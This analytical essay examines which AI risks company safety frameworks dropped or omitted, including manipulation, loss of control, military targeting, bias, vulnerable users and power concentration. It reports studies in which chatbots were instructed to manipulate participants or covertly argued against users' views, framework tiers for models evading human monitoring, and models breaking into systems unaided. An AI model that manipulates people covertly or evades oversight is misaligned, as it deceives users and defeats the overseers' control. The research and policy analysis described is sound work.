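Several risks that most company policies now omit appeared on early lists. Manipulation was the main worry about GPT-2 in 2019, and self-replication and bias appeared alongside weapons in the White House commitments of July 2023. The record suggests that most of these risks were omitted for reasons other than competition with biological weapons for staff, money or political time.

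| Risk | Place on early lists | What happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Prominent in 2018 and 2019 | OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, and Google added it that September | Definitions of severe harm, then European rules |
| Self-replication | Tested in 2023 | Automated AI research took over much of its place, and loss of control returned in 2026 | Immature threat scenarios |
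| Military targeting | Partial: drones and surveillance in 2018 | Company frameworks never took it up | Frameworks look for attackers, and armies are customers |
| Discrimination | In the July 2023 commitments | Governments dropped it from testing | Politics, and definitions of severe harm |
| Harm to vulnerable users | Absent | Product rules and separate laws deal with it | It became visible only with mass use |
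| Concentration of power | Partial: state surveillance in 2018 | Company policies still omit it | No agreed test and no agency in charge |

### Manipulation

OpenAI's first safety framework tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* (2025) explained that a model's overall rating was its highest rating for any of the four. A high persuasion rating alone could therefore have held up a release. The frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no persuasion category.

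OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because the harm did not meet its definition of "severe". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves the problem to the company's other policies, including limits on using its products for political campaigns or lobbying. OpenAI also pointed to its support for state bills on labelling AI-generated content. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a question for society and regulators. Mowshowitz objected to the removal, having considered the category one of the best things about the first framework, partly because competitors lacked it.

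Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. They attributed it to the company's own research on manipulation, but European rules probably mattered too. The EU's code had made manipulation a compulsory risk in July, and the Google update also discusses models that interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations, which is very close to the code's wording on loss of control.

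Google and OpenAI disagree less about persuasion than their lists of risks suggest. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for a highly manipulative model, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI also thinks that much of the remedy lies with society, which helps it justify leaving persuasion off its list.

Google has since shown that developers can test for manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a model or to a comparison without AI, then measured their attitudes again, along with their choices. Researchers instructed some of the models to manipulate participants. The tasks included simulated investments and choices between dietary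 supplements, and the models were least effective on health topics. Success in one field did not predict success in another, so a single manipulation score would mean little. Google has used these methods to test Gemini 3 Pro.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with expert human persuaders. In one study, 56 elite debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not close the gap. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, which suggests that the advantage came mostly from supplying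 more information. In another study, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

Everyone in those studies had agreed to a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't asked to discuss politics. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, the covert campaign moved opinion by about 1 percentage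 point and the conversation by about 21.

The covert effect was smaller partly because many participants never saw the subject mentioned. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never encountered it. Low exposure does not explain the whole difference, because passing remarks also persuaded much less than open argument. If the entire effect came from the 60% who did encounter the subject, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

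These results support OpenAI's doubts about testing persuasion before release, since a model that shifts opinion by 21 points in a survey may shift it by only 1 point in ordinary use. They do not show that manipulation is harmless, because Velez and colleagues studied a company steering its own users on one little-discussed policy. Fraudsters and political campaigns start the conversation themselves, and Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

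OpenAI did not say it needed the persuasion team for biology. Weapons scenarios may still have indirectly affected how OpenAI treated persuasion, if it defined severe harm with weapons in mind, but the framework does not show whether it did.

### Loss of control

In 2023, AI self-replication was nearly as well established as a concern as biological weapons. Outside testers had checked GPT-4 for it, and both the White House commitments and Biden's executive order mentioned it. Google DeepMind (2024) made autonomy one of the four areas of its first safety framework, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

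Google DeepMind and OpenAI both gave autonomy less priority in 2025. In February, Google DeepMind removed it as a separate danger, saying that new thresholds for deceptive models covered the same risks. In April, OpenAI divided "model autonomy" into three parts. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and moved the other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, to its research categories because their threat scenarios were not "sufficiently mature". By December 2025, Magic, a coding start-up, was the only company in METR's comparison that listed autonomous replication among its main threats.

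Automated AI research took the place of escape. Developers can observe automated research in their own offices, whereas testing for escape requires them to imitate the outside world. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google says it can judge its thresholds partly from records of how much AI has sped up its own work. The shift clearly reflects a preference for risks that are easier to observe, though OpenAI also cited severity, saying that self-improvement could produce new dangers faster than anyone could track them.

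Mowshowitz objected to covering only named dangers, especially for autonomous replication, where a model may do something its developers did not think of. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring itself to also report on its safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches a high level in any tracked category.

Loss of control became more prominent again in 2026. In April, Google merged misalignment with AI research and added a level that a model reaches when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further precautions. Google must then reassess the risk periodically, including from high-stakes internal use. OpenAI's governance framework, published on 28 May, has three tiers for loss of control. At the highest tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether a model is evading human control. OpenAI still calls these tiers exploratory,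 except where they concern self-improvement.

Loss of control returned partly because OpenAI wrote the document to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Events probably contributed too. By that summer, models had broken into computer systems without a human attacker, and in December Congress had a draft bill before it that would let the government require a set level of human oversight. Biological weapons were on every one of these lists, so their presence did not stop loss of control from returning.

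### Military targeting and surveillance

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) make the most direct charge of displacement in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that the focus on CBRN weapons "has occluded a much-needed conversation" about military use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Commercial models are trained on large amounts of personal data, which can also help an army locate someone, yet policymakers worried about dangerous biological data and not about personal data. Their remedies for CBRN risks, such as thresholds based on computing power, did not address targeting and covered almost no existing models. Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to remove personal data from training, and think that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

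In 2024 their best evidence of harm came from Israeli targeting systems that, as they acknowledged, were not general-purpose models. For language models they relied mainly on proposals and contractors' advertisements. By 2026 there was more evidence. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) report in *Testing the Limits* that American forces used language models to identify and rank targets in Iran, where those forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Sarah Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey teaches international law. They cite the monitoring group Airwars, which counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in the first 40 days, though the count does not show how many involved a model's mistake.

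According to Shoker and Dorsey, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to sell include nothing on military decisions or the laws of war. The two propose testing the model together with its interface, the officers who use it, the chain of command, and the pace of work. An officer with seconds to approve a target may accept an answer they would question if they had more time, an effect that ordinary benchmarks cannot detect.

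The public dispute over military AI in 2026 focused on the narrower question of which uses a company may refuse, such as weapons that fire without human involvement. It began in February as a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Shoker and Dorsey think these "red lines" set a very low bar and draw attention away from tools that advise a human. Khlaaf agrees, and adds that the models are too inaccurate for targeting regardless of the contract's terms.

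Supporters of AI targeting answer that better intelligence spares civilians. The Pentagon has reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to check information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody outside the Pentagon has verified the figure. As Shoker and Dorsey reply, a faster check is also not necessarily more accurate.

In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) share the critics' alarm but blame the failures in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran mainly on weak oversight, in which a human formally approves each decision but has strong incentives to go along with the machine. If they are right, a better test at the AI company would fix only part of the problem. Governments had also given military AI its own rules. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and Biden's order called for a separate memorandum on national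 security uses. The subject was missing from safety frameworks partly because other officials were in charge of it. That division of responsibility is less reassuring now because the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

Khlaaf and colleagues are right that safety frameworks leave out military use, but their evidence for the cause is weaker. The frameworks mostly cover outsiders who misuse a model and models that escape control. An army using a model under contract is neither, so the frameworks would probably have left it out even if nobody had worried about pandemics. The early list's influence is easier to see in legislation. Shoker and Dorsey point to bills such as Illinois's SB 315, which require companies to assess "catastrophic risks" and build on the commitments the companies made under Biden. Lawmakers who started from that list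 left out the same risks.

### Gaps within biological risk

Even the most prominent danger on the list has neglected parts. Company thresholds mention skilled groups and, in Anthropic's case, state programmes, but Google's threshold covers only help to "low to medium resourced actors". Trials with human participants concentrate on novices, although the scientists in Anthropic's own misuse cases were not novices.

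Chemical weapons are usually grouped with biological ones, which can hide how little testing they get. OpenAI prioritizes biology tests because biological attacks could be worse, and uses the results to judge the combined category. A chemical attack needs different materials and skills, so a model could help more with chemistry than its biology score suggests. OpenAI likewise puts nuclear weapons ahead of radiological ones in its research because they are more severe. In Amazon's planning trial, however, radiological weapons were the only type for which the model gave material help, so choosing tests by the worst outcome can direct them away from the weapons with which models help most.

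Biological design tools have received less scrutiny than chatbots. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) points out that no US federal programme systematically checks them before release. In February 2025, the non-profit Arc Institute released Evo 2, a model trained on 128,000 genomes. A month earlier, Trump had revoked the order that set a special reporting threshold for biological models. Evo 2's developers left out data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, but users of the previous version had undone the same precaution within weeks.

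These tools still had serious limits. The National Academies concluded in March 2025 that the tools could not design a working pathogen from scratch, and a bacterial genome that Evo 2 designed lacked parts it needed to function. These limits are loosening, and in August 2026 the journal *Science* published a study that engineered new viruses with AI, though these infect only bacteria.

Some of the most useful defences don't involve the AI model. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) summarises a RAND report that sets out nine measures against attackers ranging from lone individuals to state-supported groups. The measures, only some of which an AI company can carry out by itself, include tighter limits on access to the riskiest biological data, control of materials, earlier detection of misuse, and public health preparations strong enough to discourage an attack.

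Screening of DNA orders is the clearest example, and it has to be kept up to date. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that some screening software had missed toxins redesigned by AI, and that updated software caught 97% of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reports that Trump told officials to produce a revised screening policy by August 2025, and that none had appeared a year after the deadline. A White House official called Biden's policy inadequate and said a stronger one was in progress.

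Government expertise shrank in the same period. By the end of Biden's term, up to 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. Under Trump, at times nobody worked on it full time, according to former officials who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. Officials began to show more interest in 2026, and OpenAI briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks.

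Nabi instead blames preparation for natural pandemics, which he says crowds out defence against deliberate attacks. He contrasts about $20 billion for pandemic preparedness in 2024 with a proposed 35% budget cut for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for biological risks. The contrast is too sharp, because vaccines and disease surveillance would also help against many engineered outbreaks. But he is right that they would not detect suspicious DNA orders.

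Competition from chatbot testing does not explain these gaps, because AI companies paid for their own tests and several of their leaders asked Congress for mandatory screening. A danger can be at the top of every list and still lack some of its best defences, as happened in 2025, when the companies strengthened their biological safeguards while the government lost much of its biodefence staff.

### Vulnerable users, discrimination and power

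Harm to vulnerable users, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts, was not on the early lists. It became visible when millions of people began to confide in chatbots, and bereaved families and lawsuits brought it to lawmakers' attention. OpenAI studies how its models affect emotional well-being, but it does so outside its main safety framework. Each death falls far below that framework's threshold for severe harm. A company might judge the risk differently if it added up such cases across all its users.

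Discrimination was on the early lists of risks but lost its place largely for political reasons, when UK ministers and the Trump administration removed bias from their testing bodies' work. Both governments kept biology, but neither said it had removed bias to free resources for biology.

Concentration of power never had an established place in frontier AI safety agendas. The 2018 survey covered governments' use of AI for surveillance, but no policy in METR's comparison treats unchecked power as a separate threat, even though experts rated it about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks.

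### China's lists

Chinese officials started from a different classification, which Chin describes as separating risks inherent in AI's models, data and systems from risks in its use. The risks in use fall under four headings: cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. Weapons are one of the real-world risks. Manipulation of what people believe has its own heading, cognition, while discrimination and the possible loss of control over future AI both come under ethics.

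A government with large agencies for managing public opinion easily recognises "cognitive" risk, much as American security agencies recognise weapons of mass destruction. China's list is therefore good evidence that existing institutions help decide which dangers get their own heading. It also shows that a government can include weapons without making them the centre of its list. But the list is not fully independent evidence, because its sentence on weapons closely follows Biden's order.

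A longer list of risks does not guarantee more protection either. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no biological tests by mid-2025. In July 2026, OpenAI said that leading Chinese open models lacked the kind of biological safeguards American companies use. OpenAI competes with the developers of those models, so its finding should be checked independently.

### Is attention a fixed sum?

People who defend the early focus on weapons argue that it built capacity that people working on other risks now use. The best example is the British institute, which began with a small staff and subjects such as biology and cyberattacks, and now employs five of the eight researchers on the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Google added manipulation to a system of thresholds and early warnings that it had first built for other dangers. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work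 on catastrophic AI risks, paid for the experiment by Velez and colleagues. Without the alarm about catastrophe in 2023, Britain might not have spent £100 million on a testing body, and an institute devoted only to biased software would have been harder to sell to a prime minister.

Legislatures can also address more than one risk at a time. In autumn 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks, and two weeks later he signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

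A small institute can hire only so many specialists, and a safety framework has few risk categories that can delay a release, so these kinds of attention are scarcer. OpenAI's framework used to include persuasion as one of those categories but no longer does. Research on persuasion continued, but nobody at the company is now obliged to hold back a model because it is too persuasive.

The skills developed for weapons testing also suit some risks much better than others. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure persuasion by recruiting volunteers online, having each of them talk with one model, and asking them to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A realistic test of military targeting would need serving officers, classified data and the Pentagon's permission. When the risk is concentration of power, the government that funds the testers may itself be the source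 of the danger.
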